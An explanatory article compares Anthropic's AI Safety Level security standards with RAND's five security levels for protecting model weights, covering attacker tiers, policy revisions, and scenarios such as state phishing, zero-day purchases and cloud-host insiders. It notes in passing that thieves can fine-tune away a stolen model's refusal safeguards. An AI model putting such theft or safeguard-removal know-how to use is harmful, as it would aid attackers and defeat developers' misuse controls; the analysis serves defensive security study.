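# How Anthropic's AI Safety Level security standards compare with RAND's security levels

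## The two scales and what each one measures

AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and security levels (SLs) are two numbered scales for how strongly an AI developer protects its models. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced ASLs in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 1.0* (2023), a public policy on catastrophic risk that it has revised several times since. SLs come from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five degrees of defence against theft, SL1 to SL5. Both scales count upwards as protection gets stronger, and people often read ASL-3 as SL3 and ASL-4 as SL4. Whether they are right to do so depends on what each number stands for.

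### Model weights and the cost of losing them

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. For frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable of their time, the file runs to terabytes. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the developer also has to gather the data and work out the algorithmic improvements. Running the finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and three words make about four tokens). A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the design that fixes how the numbers combine, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*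 that theft saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more when talent and infrastructure are included.

The theft of a model can affect the public as well as the developer. A company that offers a model over the internet can monitor how people use it, block requests and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a thief can train the model further, and such fine-tuning is likely to make safeguards easy to bypass or remove, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The developer also can't get the copy back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

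RAND concentrated on model weights partly because they are easier to guard than the other things worth stealing from an AI company. Few people need to read the full weights, and a file of several terabytes is hard to move unnoticed, whereas many engineers need to know a model's architecture and can memorize it. A follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), extended the framework to research know-how. It relabelled the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", so SL3 and WSL3 are the same level.

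### Anthropic's scale starts from the model

Anthropic modelled its ASLs loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous biological materials. The policy is about catastrophes, which Anthropic defined in 2023 as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

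Anthropic pointed out a weakness in the biosafety analogy. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher ASLs concern models that nobody has yet built. So in 2023 it described only two levels in detail, ASL-2 for the models it then had and ASL-3 for the next step in risk, and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained a model that called for ASL-3. (In March 2025 it dropped the general promise to always define the next level's tests in advance.) ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. Anthropic listed the security measures required for ASL-1 as "None", whereas RAND's lowest level requires a system that keeps amateurs out.

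Early on, Anthropic used the label "ASL" for sets of safeguards and, more loosely, for models that needed them. Since version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, it has meant the safeguards, so "an ASL-3 model" is shorthand for a model that Anthropic keeps under ASL-3 safeguards.

A model moves to the next level when it reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that Anthropic specifies in advance. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, set four thresholds. Two concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. It reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially advance the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme. The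 other two concerned AI research. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully do the job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher, and AI R&D-5 if it can dramatically speed up AI progress.

Each threshold determines which safeguards a model needs. Deployment standards address misuse by people who have access to the model through Anthropic, and security standards address theft and unauthorised access. In 2023 Anthropic called the security standards "containment measures" and tied them to the risk that comes from merely possessing a powerful model. A threshold does not always require both kinds of standard. CBRN-3 requires the ASL-3 deployment and security standards, while AI R&D-4 requires the ASL-3 Security Standard and, instead of the deployment standard, a written case that the company has addressed the risks of a model pursuing its own goals.

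In outline, the process under version 2.2 began with Anthropic checking whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had examined in full. A model qualified after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic progress) or after six months of accumulated improvements to fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. If the model qualified, Anthropic tested it against the thresholds. Where Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it committed to treating the model as if it had crossed it. A model can therefore be under ASL-3 safeguards without anyone having shown that it has ASL-3 abilities. The company then had to write a report arguing that its safeguards met the standard. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decided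 whether they did.

Only the security half of an ASL has a counterpart in RAND's security levels. RAND's report does not cover misuse through a developer's legitimate interface, so SL3 can be compared only with the ASL-3 Security Standard, not with ASL-3 as a whole.

### RAND's scale starts from the attacker

Nevo and colleagues started with attacks instead. They interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, security staff at frontier AI companies and insider-threat specialists, and sorted attacks into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. They then defined one security level for each tier. The table gives the resources they assign to each tier and, in the last column, their wording for the matching level.

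| Attacker tier | Team | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access | Matching level: a system that... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | SL1: "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own cyber infrastructure; no access to the target | SL2: "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" of moderate effort or without a specific target |
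| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access to the target; an insider has significant access | SL3: "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4: "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" |
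| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades; state resources as in OC4 | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by these institutions |

The tiers in this table classify operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. A capable hacking group that sends a low-priority attack to many targets is working at OC2. A leading state can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserves OC5 for a handful. The tier titles are only illustrations, and where a title and the figures disagree, the figures determine the tier. A criminal gang with the money, staff and reach of an intelligence service would belong in OC4.

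The budgets cover a single operation and exclude what the attacker already owns. A state that has spent years building tools and access can mount one more attack for far less than the full cost of developing it, so $10 million at OC4 buys that state much more than it would buy a newcomer. OC3 groups outside professionals with a disgruntled employee who may have very little money but a great deal of access. Nevo and colleagues justify this grouping by arguing that a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the specific measures overlap only in part.

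To work out defences against these attackers, the team listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to stealing the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories and range from familiar attacks, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password or attacking outdated software, to wiretaps, bribery, compromised suppliers and an armed break-in. They also include zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Most have already worked against real targets. With the experts' help, the team scored how feasible each vector was for each tier of attacker against an average technology company with ordinary security, from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent).

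RAND assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on the relevant vector. Bribery, for instance, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Getting an agent hired as an employee scores 1 up to OC3 and 3 for OC4, so defences against planted staff start at SL4. RAND counts eight vectors that are out of reach up to OC3 but feasible above it. The scores in its table give nine, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. RAND also adjusted the results through further rounds of consultation, so the example controls it lists for each level (its "benchmark") rest on expert judgement as well as on the scores.

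### "Likely" and "plausibly"

The definitions of SL1 to SL4 all depend on the phrase "can likely thwart". Nevo and colleagues put percentages on their feasibility scores but not on "likely", so readers have to take it in its ordinary sense of more probable than not, and perhaps much more. The definitions of SL2 and SL4 also include "most", which implies that some operations within the tier will succeed.

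That concession matters because a single successful theft is enough for a developer to lose its weights. If a defence stopped 95 percent of OC4 operations (an invented figure) and each attempt were independent, the chance of it stopping ten in a row would be about 60 percent. A system could therefore comfortably meet the wording of SL4 and still lose its weights to a state that kept trying.

An SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. An informed person must be able to defend that claim, but it could still be doubtful or even false. SL3 requires more confidence, because the system must probably withstand the attackers assigned to that level. The SL5 claim is therefore weaker, although the defences behind it are far heavier. The levels are cumulative, so an SL5 system has everything SL3 requires and would do better against any given attacker.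 Confidence is lower at SL5 because the assigned attacker is much stronger and much less is known about it.

The experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed on the details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. Evidence that might settle the matter is scarce, since many of the national security experts said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

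RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built facilities meant to reach SL5. The trade-off is limited connectivity and fixed software. But a design cannot show what the best-resourced states can do, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the "plausibly" wording when they reproduced the levels in 2026.

### Which question each scale answers

An ASL specifies which safeguards a model needs. To set them, Anthropic considers what the model can do, who could use that ability to do serious harm, and what protection would keep it from them. A model that crosses the CBRN-3 threshold could let many more people attempt a mass-casualty attack, so Anthropic required protection against theft by non-state adversaries. A model that crosses CBRN-4 would help state programmes, and Anthropic expected it to need ASL-4.

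An SL describes what it would take to stop a given attacker. The definition of SL4 does not establish whether a developer's newest model ought to be at SL4. RAND states that the levels do not themselves imply "what security outcomes are required", and says that choice depends on considerations such as the model's capabilities, the threat to national security and whether others already offer something similar. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the framework descriptive, a tool for working out what an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect a certain asset from a certain adversary. They add that one company might sensibly hold its weights at level 4 and its research insights at level 2.

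Anthropic's policy sets out the company's commitments about its own conduct, while RAND's levels are not binding on anyone. RAND says that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

The two scales can diverge over time because they respond to different changes. Anthropic noted in 2023 that a model that at first needs ASL-3 might later need only ASL-2 if society's defences against biological or cyber attacks improve, even if the model and the people who might steal it stay the same. RAND's levels depend on what attackers can do. If new tools bring a difficult technique within reach of a ten-person gang, a system that used to meet SL3 may no longer meet it, even though its owner has changed nothing.

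Anthropic's security standards do, however, end by naming the attackers they should stop, which is RAND's starting point. The RAND team cited Anthropic's 2023 policy, observed that developers often define such levels by the threat actors to be kept out, and wrote that their own levels "align with existing voluntary policies". They did not say which ASL aligned with which SL, but a reader could understandably make the mistake of thinking that the numbers match.

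### ASL-2 and SL2

The two scales are worded most alike at the second level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined the ASL-2 Security Standard as a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". RAND's SL2 "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts". Both definitions allow for some failures and concern attackers who take what is easy to reach.

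RAND defines its attackers more precisely than Anthropic does. Its OC2 category, "professional opportunistic efforts", means one competent person working for several weeks with $10,000. Anthropic gives no figures for "opportunistic attackers", so the phrase could cover all of OC2 or only its weaker half, though all of OC2 seems the more natural reading.

Anthropic's ASL-2 requirements and RAND's SL2 benchmark also have similar controls, in places with almost the same phrasing. Both include supplier security reviews, visitor logs, security keys for sensitive operations, control over copies of the weights, procedures for lost devices, bug bounties and mandatory external reviews. It is hard to tell who influenced whom. RAND's interviewees included eight senior information security staff from frontier AI companies, so each side may have influenced the other.

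ASL-2 calls for an insider risk programme that ties access to job roles, whereas RAND's benchmark introduces an insider threat programme only at SL3. RAND excludes insiders from its SL2 threat model, though it warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. Anthropic does not promise that an ASL-2 system would stop an insider, even though the standard includes this control.

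### Three senses of "correspond"

The second level shows that "ASL-N corresponds to SL-N" can mean at least three things.

Saying that an ASL standard matches a RAND security level can mean that both are supposed to stop the same attackers. This can be tested by comparing which attackers each definition includes and excludes, and what resources it assumes they have. ASL-2 and SL2 probably match in this sense, though the missing figures could change that conclusion.

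Saying that an ASL standard matches a RAND level can mean that both ask for the same measures. But two levels can require different measures and still stop the same thief. RAND accepts that the best arrangement for a particular organisation may differ from its benchmark, and treats the benchmark mainly as a way to notice when a developer consistently falls short. A long list of shared controls can also mislead, because extra investment against hackers does not make up for a gap in physical security, and a single neglected copy of the weights can make the other protections useless.

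Calling an ASL standard and a RAND level equivalent can also mean that both require the same strength of proof, in how sure one must be that the defences work and in who must be convinced. For ASL-3, Anthropic's policy requires a written case, which is accepted or rejected by named officers who work for the company. RAND includes a degree of confidence in its definitions but appoints no one to judge it, so there is no official body to confirm or deny a developer's claim to have reached SL3. RAND's report calls deciding which real systems meet a level "challenging and even controversial".

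A company could install every control in RAND's SL3 benchmark without learning whether they would stop a criminal group. Another company could stop the same group with fewer controls and have test results that show this.

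## What the ASL-3 Security Standard says and where it cites RAND

Anthropic published four versions of the ASL-3 Security Standard between September 2023 and May 2025. The first was in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic rewrote the standard in full in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which has only a date on its cover but was later numbered 2.0. Version 2.1, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), left the standard's wording unchanged. Version 2.2, published six weeks later, changed one footnote about employees. That text stood until Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, according to the company's online version history (Anthropic, 2026).

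| Version | Groups in scope | Groups out of scope | References to RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 19, 2023 | Non-state attackers, whether persistent or opportunistic, including hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies; states, but only in that theft must cost them "significant expense" | About ten non-state actors with state-level resources or backing | Measures "developed in consultation with" the authors of a forthcoming RAND report; summary of measures "based on" that report |
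| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Hacktivists; criminal hacker groups; organised cybercrime groups; terrorist organisations; corporate espionage teams; internal employees; state-sponsored programmes that use broad, non-targeted techniques | State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic; about ten non-state actors with state-level resources or backing that can build novel attack chains using zero-days; "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | The title of RAND's report, under "existing guidance" to follow "where appropriate" |
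| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | Same as 2.0 | Same as 2.0 | Same as 2.0 |
| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Same as 2.0, except that "internal employees" now covers only basic insiders, who have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights | Same as 2.0, plus every other state-compromised insider and all sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it | Same as 2.0 |

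A novel attack chain is a new sequence of intrusion steps built for a particular target. A state-compromised insider is someone inside the company who works for a government, willingly or not.

### From "unlikely to steal" to "highly protected"

The main promise changed along with the lists. In 2023 Anthropic promised to make non-state attackers "unlikely to be able to steal model weights". Since version 2.0 it has aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic did not define "highly protected" or put a probability on it. The summary in the same document has narrower wording, "highly protected against non-state attackers", which does not show that some state programmes and Anthropic's own employees are also in scope.

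The 2023 wording is close to RAND's "can likely thwart", because a system that thieves are unlikely to beat will likely thwart them. The later wording is further from it, which is a little surprising, since RAND published its report in late May 2024 and Anthropic added the same phrase to its policy that October, though only in the definition of ASL-2. Anthropic could have copied RAND's definition if it had wanted to present ASL-3 as RAND's SL3. That it didn't is only weak evidence against an intended match, because the difference could also be a drafting accident.

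### The clause on states

In version 1.0, Anthropic also promised security that should prevent advanced attackers such as governments from stealing the weights "without significant expense", and an appendix called for "some defense against state-level attackers". Anthropic did not say how much expense was "significant", or whether ASL-3 would have succeeded or failed if a theft cost $10 million, RAND's ceiling for a standard operation by a leading state.

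Version 2.0 drops the 2023 promise to make theft expensive for states and instead divides state-sponsored programmes by technique. Those that use broad, non-targeted methods are in scope, and those that target Anthropic specifically, through novel attack chains or by compromising an insider, are out of scope. Anthropic now promises to be "highly protected" against states that try known techniques on many companies at once, which is a stronger commitment than making theft expensive. It no longer promises anything against states that single it out. In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had "clarified which actors are in and out of scope", which understates the change.

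Anthropic's actual defences have not necessarily weakened. Controls that stop a criminal group will also slow a state down and cost it money, even if no one has promised that they will. Anthropic said it left out targeted state operations because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to what state programmes can already do. That reason covers a state's own use of a stolen model, but not the possibility that the state passes the model on to somebody else.

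Anthropic already excluded about ten well-backed non-state actors in 2023, in a footnote that explained "non-state attackers". Version 2.0 moved this exclusion into the main text and added the detail about novel attack chains and zero-days.

### What Anthropic has to show

In 2023 the standard was mostly a summary of measures. Since version 2.0 Anthropic has instead listed four criteria that it must satisfy to show that it is "highly protected":

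- **Threat modelling.** Anthropic must connect the assets worth stealing with the attackers and routes that threaten them, and plan how to revise that picture. It suggests MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.
- **Security frameworks.** It must align with industry-standard frameworks and extend them where needed. This criterion has five parts: perimeters and access controls, security over the life cycle of software and hardware, monitoring, resourcing, and existing guidance.
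- **Audits.** It must develop plans to assess both the design and the working of its security programme and to share the findings with management.
- **Third-party environments.** It must document how a model will meet the other criteria when it runs on a partner's systems.

Anthropic states much of the detail under these headings as expectations. For example, it expects access controls to include encryption and physical security, and it expects to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees on security or closely related work. It also expects audits to include independent checks of its threat model and tests by well-known red-teamers, who attack a system with its owner's permission. But the audit criterion calls for plans, so on a strict reading Anthropic could meet it before any audit takes place.

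Anthropic said in the changelog that it wanted requirements to be "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more. The rewritten standard describes attackers more precisely, which makes ASL-3 easier to compare with RAND's attacker tiers. It is less precise about defences, so comparing it with RAND's benchmark measures is harder.

If a model needs ASL-3 and Anthropic cannot show that it meets these criteria, Anthropic commits to restricting deployment and further scaling. It may use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on a single-purpose, isolated network. If the interim security measures also fall short, it must delete the weights. It must also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard is in place. Once the safeguards have passed, Anthropic must re-approve them at least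 once a year.

### How RAND's place in the policy shrank

Anthropic referred to RAND's work twice in the 2023 standard. In the main text, it wrote that it had developed the ASL-3 measures in consultation with researchers writing a forthcoming RAND report. In an appendix, it named two of them, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, and presented its summaries of the ASL-2 and ASL-3 measures as previews based on their work.

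Readers could not check this strong claim about where the measures came from at the time, because RAND did not publish for another eight months. Anthropic also did not mention RAND's five security levels or say which of them its ASL-3 measures came from.

In version 2.0, RAND's report is the first of eight entries in a list at the end of the security frameworks criterion, where Anthropic undertakes to align "where appropriate with existing guidance on securing model weights". The other entries are advice on deploying AI systems from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, the AI management standard ISO 42001, two industry initiatives, and three general security frameworks. The sentence does not include RAND's name, so a reader has to recognise the report's title or follow the link. Anthropic kept this wording in versions 2.1 and 2.2.

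Anthropic did not explain in the changelog why RAND's role had shrunk. Most likely, the company removed the credit to RAND when it removed the measures it had credited RAND for.

### The list that Anthropic promised

In 2023 Anthropic also promised that, once RAND's report was out, it would publish "a more comprehensive list" of its implemented measures for ASL-2 and for ASL-3, including components that the summaries left out. The ASL-3 list was to appear "below", presumably in the policy itself. The October 2024 policy, the first after RAND's report, contains neither the lists nor a renewed promise to publish them.

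That October, Anthropic published on its website a description of 17 security measures that it planned for ASL-3. The description is more detailed than the 2023 summary. For instance, an employee who wanted access to model weights would need a hardware security key, a stated justification and another employee's approval, and the access would be temporary. Anthropic had promised that a document of public commitments would include a list of the measures it had implemented. The web page instead lists planned measures, though Anthropic said many were already in place, and it called the descriptions "non-binding".

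Anthropic no longer names RAND in the 17 measures of its 2024 plan, but it probably still drew on its RAND-based summary from 2023. In 2023 Anthropic asked for "strict inventory management tracking all software components used in development and deployment", and the 2024 entry on software inventories is nearly identical. Both texts also include decoys to catch intruders and sweeps of the premises.

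Whether Anthropic broke its promise for ASL-3 is arguable. It had set no deadline, and in October 2024 it had not yet put ASL-3 into effect, so it could not have given a full list of implemented measures. It also had a reason to withhold details, since a complete account of a company's defences helps attackers.

Anthropic's failure to keep the ASL-2 promise is harder to excuse, because those measures were already in force. The company reprinted the 2023 summary almost word for word under six headings instead of giving a longer list. The new text is slightly shorter because Anthropic had removed a commitment to watch for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

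At the same time, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the 2023 policy and reported four instances in which it had fallen short of the letter of the policy. All four concerned its tests of what models can do, and the missing lists were not among them. Either the company thought its October plan was enough, or it had overlooked the promise.

### What Anthropic reported when it activated ASL-3

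Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* is the closest thing to a list of implemented measures. Anthropic published it in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 as the first model under ASL-3. The document describes some of the more than 100 new controls and refers readers to an online trust centre for the company's ASL-2 practices.

Anthropic went through the standard's criteria one by one. In the part on existing guidance, it listed SOC 2 Type 2, CSA STAR Level 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, which are certifications and attestations from outside assessors. It added that its programme incorporated standards from NIST 800-53 (a US government catalogue of security controls), the Secure Software Development Framework and "other recognized cybersecurity frameworks". The main text does not mention RAND. The title of RAND's report appears only in an appendix, where Anthropic reprinted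 the standard from version 2.2.

The omission is odd because RAND's report is the only entry in the policy's list that is wholly about protecting model weights. A software company with no model weights could earn most of the certifications that Anthropic named. Anthropic may still have compared its controls with RAND's benchmark measures without writing about it, or may have counted RAND among the "other" frameworks. In its threat model, Anthropic sorted attacks into six vectors, such as compromised employee devices and attacks on suppliers, but did not relate them to the 38 vectors in RAND's catalogue.

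The description of attackers is also looser than the policy's. Anthropic put "nation-state attackers" and any group at the level of an "advanced persistent threat" (usually a skilled group that gets into a target and stays there unnoticed) out of scope. Apart from the insiders, the policy excludes only state programmes that target Anthropic, and about ten other groups.

Security and related work took up 5.2 percent of Anthropic's staff, just inside the range predicted in the standard. It is less clear whether Anthropic concluded that it met the security standard as a whole. Anthropic wrote that it believed its deployment measures met the standard for deployment, and quoted that standard's wording. In the chapter on security, it matched measures to every criterion but did not state that it was now "highly protected". However, the release of Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 implies that the chief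 executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had judged that it was.

### Derivation, alignment and equivalence

A company that cites RAND's report might mean that its measures came from the report, that it will follow the report, or that it has reached one of the report's levels. In its 2023 references, Anthropic claims that its measures came from the report. These references show that RAND's authors influenced the first ASL-3 measures, and they give some support to the idea that the two scales have a common origin. But a summary based on a draft can leave things out, and taking measures from the report in 2023 did not commit Anthropic to following the final version.

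The 2024 and 2025 references loosely commit Anthropic to aligning with RAND's report. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves the choice to Anthropic, and the commitment doesn't specify which RAND security level to meet. Because RAND's benchmark differs by level, a company could align with the report by adopting the measures for SL2.

Anthropic named no RAND security level, so it did not claim that ASL-3 is equivalent to one. It did not mention SL3 in any of the four versions of the standard, in the October 2024 plan or in the activation report. Readers who treat ASL-3 as SL3 therefore cannot cite those documents as support.

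Anthropic's employees may have compared ASL-3 with RAND's levels in interviews or talks, and the weight of such a remark would depend on who made it. The board must approve changes to the policy, but where the text is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer. If either of them said that ASL-3 meant SL3, that might settle a doubtful case, whereas the same remark from a security engineer would be an opinion. Even those two would have trouble reconciling an equivalence with the lists of groups in and out of scope. The lists are the most definite part of the standard, and Anthropic wrote them without using RAND's attacker tiers.

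## Criminals, companies and states: where the attacker definitions differ

Anthropic doesn't use RAND's tiers in its lists of attackers, but most of the groups can still be matched to them. RAND's examples of attackers at SL3 include many world-renowned criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial espionage organisations. Its examples at SL4 include many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. The table uses these examples and the tier figures to place the outside groups that Anthropic names in version 2.2 of its policy.

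| Group in Anthropic's policy | Under ASL-3 | Likely RAND tier | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists | In scope | OC1 or OC2; OC3 for an organised group | RAND's examples do not include them |
| Criminal hacker groups | In scope | OC2 for untargeted or low-priority attacks; OC3 for a serious attempt | The same group can appear in both tiers |
| Organised cybercrime groups | In scope | OC3 | RAND's SL3 examples cover "many" of the best-known groups, not all |
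| Terrorist organisations | In scope | OC3 if well resourced; otherwise OC1 or OC2 | Anthropic sets no level of resources |
| Corporate espionage teams | In scope | OC3 | A very large company could pay for an OC4 operation |
| State programmes using broad, non-targeted techniques | In scope | Anywhere from OC2 to OC4 | The answer depends on whether one counts the whole campaign or one victim's share |
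| State programmes that target Anthropic | Out of scope | Usually OC4; OC5 for a top priority | A cheap attempt could fall in OC3 or lower |
| About ten non-state actors with state-level resources or backing | Out of scope | OC4 or above | Anthropic does not name them |

The popular reading, which equates ASL-3 with SL3, is roughly right for outside attackers alone. In the table, the groups in scope for ASL-3 are mainly at OC3 or below, and the excluded groups are mainly at OC4 or above. But Anthropic sets no spending limit for corporate espionage teams, so some OC4 operations are in scope. It also excludes state attacks that are weak enough for SL3 to cover.

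### Resources against identity, aim and technique

These exceptions come from a difference in method. RAND ranks operations by their resources and treats the tiers as thresholds along a continuum, so a system that can stop an OC3 operation should also stop any weaker one.

Anthropic sorts attackers by who they are, whether they have singled out the company and whether their technique is new. It considers resources only when it excludes about ten non-state actors. These criteria don't rank attackers by strength, so a clumsy state attack on Anthropic alone is out of scope even though a much stronger criminal attack is in scope.

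Anthropic's wording on states also conflates whether an attack is targeted with whether its method is new. Anthropic explains "broad-based and non-targeted techniques" as "not novel attack chains", and gives novel attack chains as one example of how a state might target it. But a state can use a familiar method against one company, or a new method against thousands.

Both ways of defining attackers are more useful for planning a defence, and for judging afterwards whether a company kept its promise, than they are during an attack. A defender who finds an intruder may not know who sent them or how much the operation cost, and RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats go undiscovered for years.

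### A state team on a small budget

Suppose a foreign intelligence service gives three people two months and $50,000 to break into Anthropic's systems. They send a few engineers convincing emails carrying malware that security companies already know about.

This invented operation is too large for OC2, which allows one person and $10,000, but well within OC3's limits of ten people and $1 million, so an SL3 system should probably stop it. Under Anthropic's policy it appears to be out of scope, even if the technique is not novel, because the state has targeted the company. In its activation report, Anthropic counted only "undifferentiated attacks" by state-sponsored groups as in scope.

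The team's RAND category changes if it can use resources its service already owns, which RAND's budgets exclude. For example, RAND says a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop but far less to reuse. A team with access to a stock of such tools, and to its government's power to intercept communications, is working at OC4 even if it spends only $50,000 itself. Neither SL3 nor ASL-3 covers an attack by such a team.

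In a low-budget attack by a state, the difference between the definitions matters most if the attack succeeds. The owner of a system that was supposed to meet SL3 would have to explain how a small operation had beaten it, while Anthropic could answer that it had never promised to stop a state that targeted it.

### A criminal syndicate that buys a zero-day

Suppose ten professional criminals spend several months attacking Anthropic and pay $500,000 for a zero-day. That is half of OC3's maximum budget, so the operation falls within OC3. RAND also advises defenders at SL3 to assume that attackers may have zero-days, inside access or better knowledge of the system than its own developers.

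ASL-3 is also meant to protect against the syndicate, because Anthropic includes organised cybercrime groups without limiting the techniques they use. A group counts among the ten or so excluded actors only if it has state-level resources or backing and can develop novel attack chains that use zero-days. Buying one flaw does not show that the syndicate meets either condition.

If the syndicate spent more, say $1.5 million on three flaws at $500,000 each, it would exceed the OC3 limit and SL3 would no longer cover the operation. The syndicate would remain in scope for ASL-3 as long as it lacked state-level resources or backing. Anthropic may not have meant to promise that much protection, because its activation report put all actors at the level of an advanced persistent threat out of scope, and this syndicate might well be at that level.

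### A mass state campaign through a supplier

A state slips malicious code into an update for a widely used program, and Anthropic happens to be one of the thousands of companies that install it.

The campaign is probably in scope, since Anthropic planned against supply chain attacks, including compromised software libraries and attacks on cloud providers. Although the campaign is broad, it does not fit neatly into Anthropic's description of the state attacks in scope, because the route through the supplier may be new. It also falls outside the exclusion, because the state has not targeted Anthropic.

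The campaign is hard to place on RAND's scale because its effort can be counted in two ways. Building it might take 100 people working for a year, which is OC4. But RAND also places untargeted attacks by capable hacker groups in OC2, and the state may have spent almost nothing on Anthropic in particular. The budget of the whole campaign is the safer guide for a defender, because the malicious update is equally sophisticated for every victim. If that is right, the campaign is beyond what SL3 is meant to stop, while ASL-3 probably includes it among the attacks it covers. An SL3 system would still have some protection, since RAND expects its owner to monitor and secure the full supply chain.

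The state's operators may later review their list of victims and notice that Anthropic is on it. Once they start trying to reach the weights by hand, the attack is targeted and Anthropic's promise no longer applies. Anthropic's staff would have no way of knowing when the attack became targeted.

### Staff of a cloud company that hosts the weights

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their cloud customers. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka argued that this puts Anthropic in breach of its own policy.

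Habryka's argument starts with ASL-3's coverage of corporate espionage teams, which he took to include teams at the three cloud companies. Claude is available in many of their cloud regions, so the weights are probably in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive ordered a theft, staff could make small changes to the access logs or redirect traffic meant for a new server to a different machine. A competent team with unlimited physical access to that machine could then extract the weights. If this is right, Anthropic is not "highly protected" against a group it has named.

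Much of this is inference. Habryka did not know what safeguards Anthropic had agreed with its hosts, though he thought it unlikely that Anthropic could verify who had physically accessed each machine. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, but only about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that Anthropic had promised something it was not doing, though he did not call the arrangement particularly reckless.

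Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, with no exception for cloud hosts. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. In the activation report, Anthropic required hosts to have equivalent controls, such as multi-party code review, audit logging and protections against insiders, which partly supports his claim. Those controls would hinder a lone technician but would do less against a theft ordered by an executive, who might also have authority over the people who run them.

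Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, answered that the attack was out of scope. In May 2025 Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it defined by their access to systems that process model weights, and he thought that definition could include people at a cloud host. He cited a CISA definition of insider threats that seemed to support him. Clinton later told Habryka that the May change addressed his concerns.

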